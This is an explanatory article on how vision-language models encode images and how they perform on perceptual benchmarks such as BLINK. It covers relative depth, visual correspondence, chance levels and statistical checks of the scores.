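# How well vision-language models judge depth, position and visual matches

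## How a vision-language model reads an image

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to identify plants, read receipts, explain charts and work through screenshots. Research papers often call them multimodal large language models. A model that can name a bird from a blurry photo may still get wrong things that people judge at a glance, such as which of two objects is nearer to the camera or which piece fills a gap in a picture. On a 2024 test of such judgements, the best models at the time scored not far above guessing. By late 2026, the best models are well above guessing on several of these judgements but still far below people on others. These results are easier to understand with some knowledge of how a model processes an image.

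### From pixels to image tokens

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, which are rows of numbers. A small network, called the projector or merger, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a useful example because the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its design.

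Suppose a user uploads a photo of a kitchen with two red circles on it, A on the kettle and B on the window frame, and asks which circled point is nearer. The encoder divides the photo into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns the colour values of each patch into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches. The final vector for a patch of kettle handle therefore reflects its surroundings as well as its own pixels. Most Qwen3-VL models use SigLIP 2, a Google encoder with roughly 400 million parameters. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses an encoder of the same type and size, with 27 layers and an output of 1,152 numbers per patch.

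The merger then compresses each block of two by two neighbouring patches into one vector, called an image token, of the length the language model expects. In Qwen3-VL, each image token covers an area of 32 by 32 pixels. The image tokens replace a placeholder in the text of the prompt, and the language model processes them exactly as it processes words, as *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes for a small model with the same layout. The language model then computes its answer from the image and question together, one piece of a word at a time.

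Qwen3-VL attaches a code for height and width to every image token, because turning a grid of patches into a list would otherwise lose each patch's position. The language model therefore receives each patch's position in the flat image, but it gets no such code for distance from the camera. To judge that a kettle is nearer than a window, it has to use what the patches contain, such as which object overlaps the other, how large each one looks, and how the lines of the worktop converge. Qwen3-VL also uses a method called DeepStack, which takes vectors from three levels of the image encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. This is meant to preserve simple visual detail from the encoder's earlier layers alongside the more abstract description in its final output.

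The three-part layout is common but not universal. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 4 has no image encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a single matrix multiplication turns each raw patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a vector for the language model, and 35 million parameters replace the 550 million in the encoder of the larger Gemma 4 models. On the report's visual benchmarks, which cover academic questions, mathematics, medicine, infographics and document parsing, this version scores between the smaller and larger Gemma 4 models with encoders, so a separate encoder is not essential for that sort of question. Those benchmarks provide little evidence about depth or matching.

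The leading closed models are harder to describe because their developers do not publish the design. OpenAI's developer guide gives the patch size for GPT-6 Astra, 32 pixels, and the rules for shrinking large images. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives similar information for Claude, which uses 28-pixel blocks. Neither guide describes an encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture as a mixture-of-experts transformer (a network that activates only some of its parts for each input) with native support for several kinds of input. Outsiders can test these models by scoring their answers to questions, but experiments that examine a model's internal vectors have to use open models.

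### A worked example

The figures here are an illustration, with sizes that give round numbers. Take a photo 1,024 pixels high and wide, with a circle 20 pixels across drawn on it, and suppose the software shrinks the photo to 448 by 448 pixels before the encoder receives it. Patches of 14 pixels, the size in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, form a grid of 32 by 32, which makes 1,024 patches. Merging them in fours leaves 256 image tokens. (Qwen3-VL's 16-pixel patches would give 784 patches and 196 tokens.)

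Resizing the photo shrinks the circle to 20 × 448 / 1,024 = 8.75 pixels across. Each patch is 14 pixels on a side, and each image token covers a square of 28 pixels on a side. The circle fills about 60 of the 784 pixels in that square, or 8%. Unless it straddles a border, it enters the language model's input mainly through one of 256 vectors, which also represents the part of the kettle around it.

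The encoder can still record the circle. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours is 588 numbers, and an encoder that outputs a vector of 1,152 numbers per patch has room for all of them. But the model must have learned to keep a small red circle and its exact position among everything else the vector could record.

Current models seldom shrink a photo of this size so hard. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula for Qwen3-VL, which is height times width divided by 1,024, so the unshrunk photo becomes 1,024 image tokens. Google's Gemma 3 is thriftier. As *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, its encoder takes an image at 896 by 896 pixels, produces 4,096 patch vectors and then averages them in blocks of sixteen, which again leaves 256. For the same photo:

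| Model | Image tokens | Original pixels behind each token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 256 | 64 × 64 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1,024 | 32 × 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,024 | 32 × 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,369 | 28 × 28 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the number of patches, before the surcharge that OpenAI adds for billing. A circle 20 pixels across is smaller than the area a single token covers, even in the finest of these grids.

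More image tokens help with some questions, but resolution alone looks like an incomplete explanation for the errors. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models of different sizes on four benchmarks of high-resolution images and varied the input image size. For the Qwen models, this changed the number of image tokens from about 37 to about 15,000. The study followed each question through every setting of a model series, and in 30.7% of these cases average accuracy stayed below 20%. In those cases, the probability that the models gave to the right option rose by only 0.014 between the quarter of settings that used the least computation and the quarter that used the most. The fitted curves suggest that errors in reading text and identifying objects would mostly vanish with enough scale, but that the error for reasoning about scenes in aerial and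 satellite images would level off at 78%. These benchmarks mix many skills and do not specifically test judgments about marked points, and a larger setting often meant a larger language model as well as more tokens. Researchers disagree about which part of the model causes the remaining errors.

### What training on captions rewards

Vision-language models learn much of what they know about images from captioned images. SigLIP encoders first learn to match images with their captions. Qwen3-VL's developers then trained the merger alone, keeping the encoder and language model fixed, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge collections and text-recognition data. The visual knowledge data centre on things with names, such as animals, plants, landmarks, food, vehicles and clothing. The developers then trained all the parts together on a wider mixture of data.

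A model learning to produce captions predicts each caption word by word, and training adjusts its parameters to make the real caption more probable. If the caption reads "a ruby-throated hummingbird at a feeder", training favours adjustments that help the model tell hummingbirds from sparrows. It doesn't favour adjustments that help the model register that the feeder hangs half a metre in front of the fence, because the caption never mentions the fence. Across billions of examples, captions consistently train the model to name things, but only the occasional "behind" or "next to" trains it to judge where they are.

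Developers have changed their training data to teach models more about spatial relationships. Qwen3-VL's team had a model rewrite web captions to say more about attributes and layout. They also added examples with phrases such as "the cup to the left of the laptop", photos with three-dimensional boxes around the objects, and a million synthetic diagrams or parts of diagrams in which the model has to point at an intersection or a corner. These changes suggest that captions alone leave a gap in spatial skills, but the evidence is indirect and does not show how much of the gap the new data close. The makers of closed models still warn customers about spatial errors. OpenAI lists precise spatial localization, with chess positions as the example, among the things its models struggle with, and Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate.

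### Standard questions and perceptual tasks

Researchers usually test vision-language models with visual question answering, which asks questions about an image, mostly about what is in it, such as "What bird is this?" *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, cites a question from the popular benchmark MMBench that asks why a hummingbird in a photo is called ruby-throated. The model only needs the image to recognise a hummingbird. The rest of the answer is general knowledge, which the language model has from text.

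The BLINK paper tested whether a model could answer questions about images from captions alone. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, wrote a detailed caption of each image, including the position of any circles drawn on it. A text-only version of GPT-4 then answered the questions from the captions. On MMBench, this method beat GPT-4V with the actual images by 5.7 percentage points. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, it scored 47.2%, which was 9.6 points below GPT-4V but still much better than guessing. On BLINK's questions, it did no better than guessing.

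A perceptual task here means one whose answer must be seen in the image and is hard to recover from a written description, such as judging which of two marked points is nearer. The caption experiment supports this distinction, but GPT-4V wrote the captions, and a model that misjudges where the circles are will write a caption that misleads any reader. The result therefore shows only that the captions available in 2024 lacked the information, and better captions might contain it.

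Perceptual tasks often use markers, such as circles, letters or boxes drawn on the image, to show which point or region the question is about. A red circle marks one place, whereas "the spot on the wall slightly above and left of the switch" could describe many. Markers also make it harder for a model to guess the answer from how scenes are usually arranged. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) replaced test images with plain grey ones and asked the same questions. One model, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, answered that it was below them, as caves usually are, and gave coordinates for the nonexistent cave. The question "is point A or point B nearer?" offers no such clue to the answer.

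A marker becomes part of what the test measures, since a model has to find the circle before it can judge the point inside it. Fu and colleagues examined 140 of GPT-4V's mistakes and attributed 20% of them to misjudging where a marker was, mostly in questions about depth and matching points. They also tested red and grey circles with radii of 5, 10 and 15 pixels on images 1,024 pixels high. Red did better than grey on all three tasks they tried, and the best size depended on the task. They chose a radius of 10 pixels, which did best on average and gives the 20-pixel-wide circle in the worked example. A low score on a marked depth question can therefore come from poor depth perception, failure to find the circle, or both.

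Most of the testing has covered four judgements of this kind. For relative depth, the model judges which of two points or objects is nearer to the camera. For relative position, it judges where objects are in relation to each other, such as whether the cat is to the left of the sofa. These questions often need no markers because the objects can be named. For visual correspondence, the model finds the physical point in a second image that is marked in the first, although the camera has moved or the light has changed. In a jigsaw task, it chooses or orders pieces of an image so that shapes, colours and textures continue across the joins.

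## The BLINK benchmark and what "near chance" means

Fu and colleagues built BLINK from 14 problems that computer vision researchers had worked on for decades, such as estimating depth or recognising the same spot in two photographs. They rewrote each problem as multiple-choice questions so that models that answer in text could attempt them. BLINK has 3,807 questions on 7,358 images, with 1,901 questions for validation and 1,906 for testing. More than half of the questions come with two to four images, and about half use markers.

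| Task | What the model has to judge | Source of the material | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Which of two points is nearer | Depth in the Wild | 50% |
| Spatial relation | Whether two objects stand in a given relation | Visual Spatial Reasoning | 50% |
| Multi-view reasoning | Whether the camera moved left or right between two video frames | Wild6D | 50% |
| Jigsaw | Which of two pieces fits a gap | TARA | 50% |
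| Object localization | Which of two boxes fits an object better | LVIS | 50% |
| Art style | Which of two paintings shares the style of a third | WikiArt | 50% |
| Visual similarity | Which of two images looks more like a third | DreamSim | 50% |
| Relative reflectance | Which of two surfaces is darker, leaving out shadow, or neither | Intrinsic Images in the Wild | 33% |
| Visual correspondence | Which of four points is the one marked in another photo | HPatches | 25% |
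| Semantic correspondence | Which of four points is the same part on a different object | SPair-71k | 25% |
| Functional correspondence | Which of four points serves the same purpose in an action | FunKPoint | 25% |
| Counting | How many of something there are | TallyQA | 25% |
| Forensic detection | Which of four images is a real photograph | Online photos and generated images | 25% |
| IQ test | Which image continues a pattern | Public online tests | 25% |

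Much of the work of building BLINK was making wrong answers that were hard to dismiss. For object localization, Fu and colleagues took a photo with a box already drawn around an object, such as a bun, and randomly shifted the box to make a worse one. The model has to choose the box that fits better. For forensic detection, they used Stable Diffusion XL to generate images from photo captions, then searched online for real photographs that matched the same captions. The reflectance questions ask about the colour of a surface, discounting the lighting. In one, point A is on a pillow and point B is on a darker wooden headboard. GPT-4V described the pillow as slightly shadowed but still chose it as the darker surface.

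### Overall scores in 2024

The overall score is the average of the 14 task scores, so every task counts equally regardless of how many questions it has. The overall chance level is averaged the same way. Seven tasks offer two options, six offer four and one offers three, which gives (7 × 50 + 6 × 25 + 33.33) / 14, or 38.09%.

On the test half, people scored 95.70%. GPT-4V scored 51.26%, Google's Gemini Pro 45.72% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 44.11%. The best open model, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, reached 45.05%, and the other twelve open models scored between 34.57% and 42.78%.

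The human score for each task comes from two of the paper's authors. They knew what the questions were testing, so other people might score a little lower, but hardly enough to matter next to a gap of 44 points.

Some models' scores probably underestimate their perception because of how the test presented images. Eight of the 14 tasks need several images, and only GPT-4V and Gemini Pro accepted more than one at a time in the test. For all the others, including Claude 3 Opus, Fu and colleagues joined the images side by side into one. When they also joined the images for GPT-4V as a check, its score fell on all eight tasks, by about 8 points on average. On visual correspondence it fell from 37.21% to 25.00%, which is chance level.

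### Measuring the distance from guessing

People use "near chance" for two different situations. A score can be close to the chance level in size, or it can be hard to tell from luck because the test has few questions. A useful measure of size is the share of the distance from guessing to people that a model has covered:

share covered = (model's score − chance level) / (people's score − chance level)

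On the whole benchmark, GPT-4V covered (51.26 − 38.09) / (95.70 − 38.09) = 13.17 / 57.61, or about 23%, of the distance from chance to human accuracy. Gemini Pro covered 13% and Claude 3 Opus 10%. The formula makes tasks with different numbers of options comparable. If human accuracy is 100%, a score of 55% covers a tenth of the distance on two-option questions and two-fifths on four-option questions.

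A program that picked answers at random on BLINK's test half would score 38.09% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so about 95% of such runs would score between 36% and 40%. GPT-4V scored 51.26% and Claude 3 Opus scored 44.11%, both far outside that range, so both models got some information from the images. Six of the 13 open models scored inside the range.

The terms "at chance" and "near chance" are therefore worth separating. A model is at chance if luck could easily produce its score. It is near chance if its score is reliably better than luck but covers less than a quarter of the gap between chance and human performance. That cut-off is arbitrary, and GPT-4V, which covers 23% of the gap, falls just under it.

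GPT-4V's depth score shows how much the number of questions matters. It scored 58.87% on the 124 depth questions in the test half, which is 73 right answers. Guessing would give 62 on average. An exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of every result at least as far from 62 as the one observed. The probability of 73 or more right answers by pure guessing is

P(X ≥ 73) = Σ C(124, k) / 2¹²⁴, summed over k from 73 to 124, ≈ 0.029

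A score of 51 or fewer is just as far from 62 in the other direction and has the same probability, so the total is about 0.059. Researchers usually want less than 0.05 before they rule out luck. One more right answer would have lowered the total to 0.038. With so few questions, GPT-4V's underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to about 68%.

Fu and colleagues also report that GPT-4V got 59.68% of the depth questions right in the validation half, or 74 of 124. Across both halves it got 147 of 248 right, and guessing would land that far above or below 50% only about 4 times in 1,000. So GPT-4V could judge depth slightly, covering about a fifth of the distance from chance to human accuracy. Its depth score was slightly above chance, but a single half of the benchmark was too small to show the difference.

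When a paper reports many scores at once, some can also pass a significance test by luck. Seventeen models on 14 tasks produce 238 scores, and if every model had guessed on every task, about a dozen would still have passed at the 0.05 level.

### Scores below chance

Several 2024 models did worse than guessing on some tasks, in some cases through bad luck. Gemini Pro got 50 of the 124 validation depth questions right (40.32%), but it got 62 of 124 on the test half, exactly the score expected from guessing.

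Other scores suggest that some models gave the same answer to every question in a task. Nine of the 13 open models scored exactly 46.32% on visual similarity, which is 63 of 136 questions. Six models, including Gemini Pro, scored exactly 41.35% on multi-view reasoning, which is 55 of 133. Different models are very unlikely to reach identical totals by judging the images. More likely, each chose one letter throughout, and that letter was the right answer to 63 questions in the first task and 55 in the second.

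A very low score usually points to unusable replies. Qwen-VL-Max, an older Alibaba model, got 3.33% on the two-option jigsaw questions, or 5 of 150. Picking the wrong piece that consistently would require being able to identify the right one, so most of its replies probably named no valid option. Fu and colleagues matched each reply to an option with fixed rules and, if those failed, with GPT-3.5, which marked refusals as failures. Refusals can therefore bring a score down to chance level even when the model isn't guessing. When Fu and colleagues ran GPT-4V with more randomness in its word choice, it often answered that it could not help, and its average score for a single run fell to 38.15%, almost exactly chance level.

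A model can also perceive something correctly but give it the wrong label. BLINK's multi-view questions define clockwise camera movement as "left". In one of them, GPT-4V answered that the camera was moving "to the right (clockwise)", which was wrong even though the movement was clockwise. A model that made this mistake consistently would score far below 50% despite perceiving the movement correctly.

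Scores at chance are also suspect. Kancheti and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B, an open model, scored 38.82% on BLINK and 49.51% on a yes-or-no test of spatial relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had scored 48.85% on the spatial test when given only a grey image. InternVL3-8B's scores could come from a weak model or from a fault that kept the images from reaching it.

### What the questions test

The wording of BLINK's questions reveals little about the answers. EvalScope, an evaluation tool from Alibaba's ModelScope, publishes the length of every prompt, and in nine of the 14 tasks all the prompts have the same length. Each of the 124 depth questions is 359 characters long, for example, so they almost certainly have the same text and differ only in their images. Kancheti and colleagues' tests on BLINK with grey images are consistent with this. Nine of the ten model set-ups scored between 34.88%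 and 40.24%, close to the calculated chance level. The tenth, a reasoning model called R1-Onevision, scored 26.67%, probably because many of its replies failed to name an option. The scoring rules also counted "cannot determine" as wrong, although it is the sensible reply to a blank image.

In the caption experiment, text-only GPT-4 did no better than guessing on BLINK when given GPT-4V's captions. This is less surprising because GPT-4V wrote the captions without being given the questions, so nothing prompted it to mention which of two circled points was nearer. With the images, GPT-4V scored 13 points above chance, which shows that it used visual information its captions left out.

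Fu and colleagues tested marker size and colour only on GPT-4V, with 100 validation questions for each of three tasks. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points, so small differences between sizes mean little. The team then used the size that worked best for GPT-4V, a radius of 10 pixels, for every model. Another model, with a different image encoder, might have done better with bigger circles, so this choice could affect comparisons between models. The finished benchmark uses red circles for correspondence questions but white ones for reflectance questions, because a red circle could confuse a judgement about colour.

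The paper's analysis of GPT-4V's errors covers ten mistakes from each task, 140 in all. Its appendix sorts them as follows:

| Type of error | Share of the 140 |
|---|---|
| Missing detail in small regions or edges | 28.5% |
| Misjudging where a circled point is | 20% |
| Confusing left and right, or up and down | 14.3% |
| Reasoning badly from a correct reading of the image | 12.9% |
| Missing the overall look of a scene | 8.6% |
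| Refusing to answer | 6.4% |
| Failing to find an object named in the question | 5.7% |

By this count, more than three-quarters of the errors were in perception, and only about one in eight was in reasoning. The numbers are rough. The paper's main text describes what seems to be the largest group differently, as invented fine detail, and puts it at 24.2%. Taking ten mistakes per task also distorts the total, because it gives every task equal weight even though GPT-4V missed 113 of 150 IQ questions on the test half and only 23 of 136 visual similarity questions. The sorting also relied on GPT-4V's explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its answers.

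### Scores since 2025

Many of the recent overall scores come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which tests competitors' models alongside its own. The table combines the 2024 results with figures from Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026). "High" refers to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

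| Model | Overall BLINK score | Share of distance covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.11% | 10% | Fu and colleagues |
| Gemini Pro | 45.72% | 13% | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | 51.26% | 23% | Fu and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4% | 44% | Bytedance Seed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.1% | 52% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| GPT-5.1 High | 69.6% | 55% | Bytedance Seed |
| GPT-5.2 High | 70.3% | 56% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
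| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6% | 56% | Bytedance Seed |
| Gemini 3 Pro High | 77.1% | 68% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 79.5% | 72% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |

None of the 2025 and 2026 models in the table is near chance overall. The best of them score about 70% of the way from chance to human accuracy, but even Seed2.0 Pro still got 20.5% of the questions wrong, compared with 4.3% for people. It leads Gemini 3 Pro by 2.4 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points if it comes from one half of BLINK, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

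OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published overall BLINK scores for the GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5 models, so the table probably understates what the best models of late 2026 can do. Small models have also improved, though unevenly. In *Harness Compilation*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model small enough for a laptop, scored 82.3% on BLINK depth questions, 54.9% on correspondence and 50.8% on reflectance. GPT-4V had scored 58.87% on depth, at most 37.21% on any correspondence task and 38.81% on reflectance.

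Scores for the same model vary with the set-up. Kancheti and colleagues measured 65.23% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, when the prompt asked only for an answer, and 61.60% when it asked for written reasoning first. *Visual-OPSD* (2026), a paper on training models that also generate images, reports 60.28% for GPT-4o and 69.86% for GPT-5. Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*, a leaderboard page that collects other people's results, lists GPT-5 at 66.5% and Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4% on the validation half. That Gemini score is 10 points above ByteDance's 77.1%, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in ByteDance's table. A secondary listing is weak evidence, so 77.1% is the safer number, but 79.5% may not be the highest score anyone has measured.

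The prompt and the half of BLINK used explain some of this variation. Fu and colleagues run their public leaderboard on the validation half with the prompts supplied in the dataset. EvalScope also uses the validation half by default, but has the model end its reply with the word "ANSWER" and a letter. Kancheti and colleagues had the model give both the letter and the text of the option. ByteDance's tables show accuracy on a single attempt, without the half or the prompt listed beside the scores. The method of averaging matters less. If every question counted equally, GPT-4V's 51.26% would become 50.6%, and chance level would become 37.8%.

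A model can score above chance overall and still be at chance on a particular task. GPT-4V scored 51.26% overall, but its accuracy was 83.09% on visual similarity, which is 71% of the way from chance to human accuracy, and 24.67% on the IQ test, which is at chance. Even a model that scores 79.5% overall could be at chance on one or two of the 14 tasks.

### Leaked questions and wrong labels

Some of the rise in scores since 2024 could come from models that were trained on the questions. The validation half is public, including its answers. The datasets behind BLINK are also public, so a developer could train on Depth in the Wild, for example, without using BLINK itself. Testing with grey images cannot detect this, because a model that had memorised a photo and its answer would need to see the photo to recall the answer.

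Comparing scores on the two halves would be a better check for leaks. GPT-4V scored 51.14% on the validation half and 51.26% on the test half, as one would expect of a model that had seen neither. A much higher validation score from a newer model would suggest a leak. ByteDance's cards give one BLINK score per model, so the comparison cannot be made from them. Leaks are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since a model that had memorised the answers would not get a fifth of them wrong, but they could account for a few points.

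Wrong labels have the opposite effect and lower the scores of good models. Fu and colleagues checked all the questions by hand and removed ambiguous ones. Their depth labels look sound, because Depth Anything, a specialist depth-estimation model, matched 97.58% of them on the validation half. The functional correspondence labels are more doubtful, because Fu and colleagues themselves scored only 80.77% on that task. They also scored 80% on a sample of 100 IQ questions, but that may reflect the difficulty of the puzzles more than errors in the labels.

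People's error rate on BLINK gives a rough upper limit on the share of wrong labels, since a person who sees an image correctly will disagree with a wrong label. Even if every human mistake marked a wrong label, a model that saw everything correctly would score about 95.7%, 16 points above Seed2.0 Pro.

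## Relative depth

Relative depth is the order of two points or objects by their distance from the camera, while metric depth is the distance itself, in metres. The order can be worked out from the distances, but it doesn't show whether a sofa stands one metre behind a mug or five. Relative depth also differs from size and layout. An object's size stays the same wherever the camera is, although a mug close to the lens can fill more of the photo than a sofa. Layout is where things stand on the ground, as on a floor plan.

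A floor plan can show objects in the correct depth order but at the wrong distances. If three chairs stand 2, 4 and 8 metres away and a plan puts them at 2, 3 and 4 metres, it correctly shows which chairs are nearer. But it shows a depth gap of 1 metre instead of 4 between the two farther chairs, so a 2-metre table that would fit between them appears not to.

### Depth cues in a single photo

A single photo does not record distances, so a viewer has to infer them from cues. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above a flat car park points level at the horizon, with a focal length (the setting that determines how large things appear) of 1,000 pixels. For a level camera like this one, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, derive where an object standing on the ground meets it in the image:

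pixels below the horizon = focal length × camera height / distance

Farther objects on the ground sit higher in the frame. A traffic cone 3 metres away meets the ground 500 pixels below the horizon, and one 6 metres away meets it 250 pixels below. Apparent size also halves when the distance doubles, because an object's height in pixels is the focal length times its real height, divided by its distance. A 60-centimetre cone is 200 pixels tall at 3 metres and 100 pixels tall at 6 metres.

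Both cues can mislead. A toy cone half the height of a full-size one, 3 metres away, is 100 pixels tall in the image, the same as the full-size cone at 6 metres. A full-size cone on a 75-centimetre wall 3 metres away has its base 250 pixels below the horizon, level with the base of the cone on the ground at 6 metres.

Other cues help to settle such cases. Occlusion shows which of two objects is nearer, because the nearer one covers part of the other, but it doesn't show how far apart they are and doesn't help if they don't overlap. In linear perspective, parallel lines, such as the sides of the parking bays, converge towards the horizon. The narrowing bays show how much ground a pixel covers at each height in the photo, so a viewer can work out that a small-looking cone beside a distant bay is full size.

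A model can often answer questions about relative depth without working out the three-dimensional scene. The rule "whichever object is lower in the picture is nearer" uses only positions in the flat image, and it is usually right in ordinary photos. Min and colleagues checked it on the depth questions of two benchmarks, setting aside pairs at nearly the same height in the image. In EmbSpatial-Bench, which uses views of indoor scenes, the farther object was higher in 976 questions and lower in 129, so a program that applied only this rule would get 88% right. In CV-Bench, which uses photos from established vision datasets, the farther object was higher in 363 questions and lower in 65, so the same program would get 85% right.

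The rule is less reliable in other collections. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) examined photos with depth-sensor readings. They found that the lower object was nearer in 76.3% of pairs that clearly differed in height in the image, and the larger-looking object was nearer in 58.1% of pairs that clearly differed in apparent size. A model can therefore often pick the nearer object from its position in the image, so high scores on photos are weak evidence that it has recovered the scene.

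### BLINK's depth questions and GeoMeter

The correct answers to BLINK's depth questions are based on human judgement rather than instrument readings, because the photos come from Depth in the Wild, where people judged which of two points was nearer.

Fu and colleagues ran the specialist model Depth Anything on the validation half, where it got 97.58% right, against 99.59% for people and 59.68% for GPT-4V, so the photos clearly contain enough information to answer the questions. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4V, which had to find the circles and understand the question. Depth Anything estimates depth at every pixel, so getting an answer from it takes only the positions of the two points and a comparison of their estimated depths.

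Newer vision-language models have closed much of this gap. Min and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, scored 84.7%, about 70% of the way from chance to human performance. The 95% confidence interval is 77.3% to 90.0%, which includes the 82.3% that Fan and colleagues found for the far smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, so the two scores are not statistically different. RoboRefer, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 million spatial examples, also scored 84.7%.

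When a model is tested on photos, it is unclear which cues it used, and it may have seen the photos in training. Azad, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models*, therefore generated their own images for a benchmark called GeoMeter, which has about 4,000 images and 11,200 questions. In the flat half, the model identifies which of several overlapping rectangles, triangles and circles is on top. In the three-dimensional half, it orders cubes, spheres and cylinders by their distance from the camera. Each image contains three or five shapes. In both halves, the model also ranks towers of four blocks by height, without counting the black platform under some of them.

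Three people answered 100 questions from each category and got 90.8% of the multiple-choice questions and 98.0% of the true-or-false questions right. GPT-4o, the best of 18 models, got 34.7% and 54.6%. Its true-or-false score is only about a tenth of the way from chance (50%) to the human score. Its multiple-choice score is harder to interpret because the number of options varies, reaching 120 when the question asks for the order of five objects. These averages also include questions about height, on which the models generally did worse than on depth.

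Some of the open models seem to have favored the answer "true", since their scores barely changed when "true" was always correct and fell sharply when "false" was. Azad and colleagues also wrote chain-of-thought prompts for 100 of the three-dimensional depth questions, telling the model to list the shapes, compare overlaps, sizes and shadows, and then give the order. The best models improved only slightly. They took this as a sign that models needed better architectures, not better prompts. Qwen3-VL has since done well on BLINK's depth questions with the usual image encoder, merger and language model, so progress, at least on photos, did not require a radically new design.

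### Testing one cue at a time

The lowest recent scores are in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026). Its benchmark, O3-D, has about 37,000 images, nearly all computer-generated. Each shows five objects of the same kind, one of which is nearer or farther than the other four, and the model has to identify that object. The odd object is larger if it is farther and smaller if it is nearer, so from a carefully chosen camera position, all five appear equally far away.

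Liu and colleagues then add cues one or two at a time. Raising the camera makes farther objects appear higher in the frame, moving it sideways makes one object cover another, and moving the odd object along the line of sight changes its apparent size. The other cues are familiar size, shadows, surface texture, haze, focus and linear perspective.

Twelve vision-language models scored between 47% and 56%, and none was significantly above the 50% chance level. Depth Anything V2, a newer version of the specialist, did much better, though not on every type of image:

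| Images | Average of the 12 models | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 48.7% | 51.8% |
| One cue | 51.7% | 65.4% |
| Two cues | 52.8% | 74.5% |
| Real photos with one or two controlled cues | 53.9% | 96.6% |
| Ordinary photos with several cues | 60.5% | 93.8% |

The first row is a check, since nobody should beat guessing on an image without cues. The specialist's 65.4% on one-cue images shows that some of these are hard or even impossible to answer. Focus blur alone, for example, cannot show whether a blurred object is in front of the sharp ones or behind them. Height in the frame is a fairer comparison, because the specialist got about 99% right from that cue alone. The vision-language models averaged 54%.

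The wording of the question influenced the answers more than the cues did. Liu and colleagues asked equivalent questions in different words, such as "closer or farther" and "in front or behind", and in both yes-or-no and two-option form. When the odd object was nearer, accuracy varied between the vocabularies with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Most models also leaned towards answering "near". People seem to have a related bias. In Depth in the Wild, the source of BLINK's depth questions, they tended to judge points near the centre of a photo as nearer.

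### Why some tests find chance and others high scores

The choice of models explains part of the difference. The twelve models in O3-D include several from 2023, such as LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, and the two commercial ones, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are small and cheap. Qwen3-VL is not among them. Min and colleagues tested old and new models on the same images, which makes the effect of the model easier to see. Their SpatialTunnel benchmark shows two objects on the inside of a square tunnel. Either object can be on the floor, a wall or the ceiling at any distance, so a model can't use height in the frame to tell which is nearer. A model's score is the average probability it gives to the right answer. NVILA-Lite-2B scored 0.49 and Molmo-7B 0.53, which is near chance, but Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.91.

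Accuracy depends just as much on the images. Zou and Marttinen tested eleven models on pairs of objects whose apparent size and height in the frame suggested either the correct depth order or the wrong one. Some images were photos with sensor readings, and others were computer-generated rooms in which objects could float in mid-air. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, ranged from near-perfect to below chance (50%).

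| Images | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|
| CV-Bench photos | 95.7% |
| SpatialTunnel, combined questions | 89.4% |
| Photos, both cues right | 89.2% |
| Photos, size misleading | 77.5% |
| Photos, height misleading | 75.0% |
| Generated rooms, both cues right | 94.4% |
| Generated rooms, size misleading | 50.2% |
| Generated rooms, height misleading | 42.8% |

A model that perceived nothing would score near 50%, so a score well below that suggests a systematic error. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, another open model, got only 7.4% right in generated rooms where height was misleading. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-VL-32B got 34.6% right where size was misleading, less than the 8-billion-parameter version.

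The generated rooms exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because objects seldom float in real rooms and a viewer who assumes that things rest on the floor is usually right. The generated rooms contain correct cues, including fog, lighting and a chequered floor, but a person might also make mistakes on such images. The photos are a better guide to ordinary performance, and on them Qwen3-VL-8B lost 12 to 14 points.

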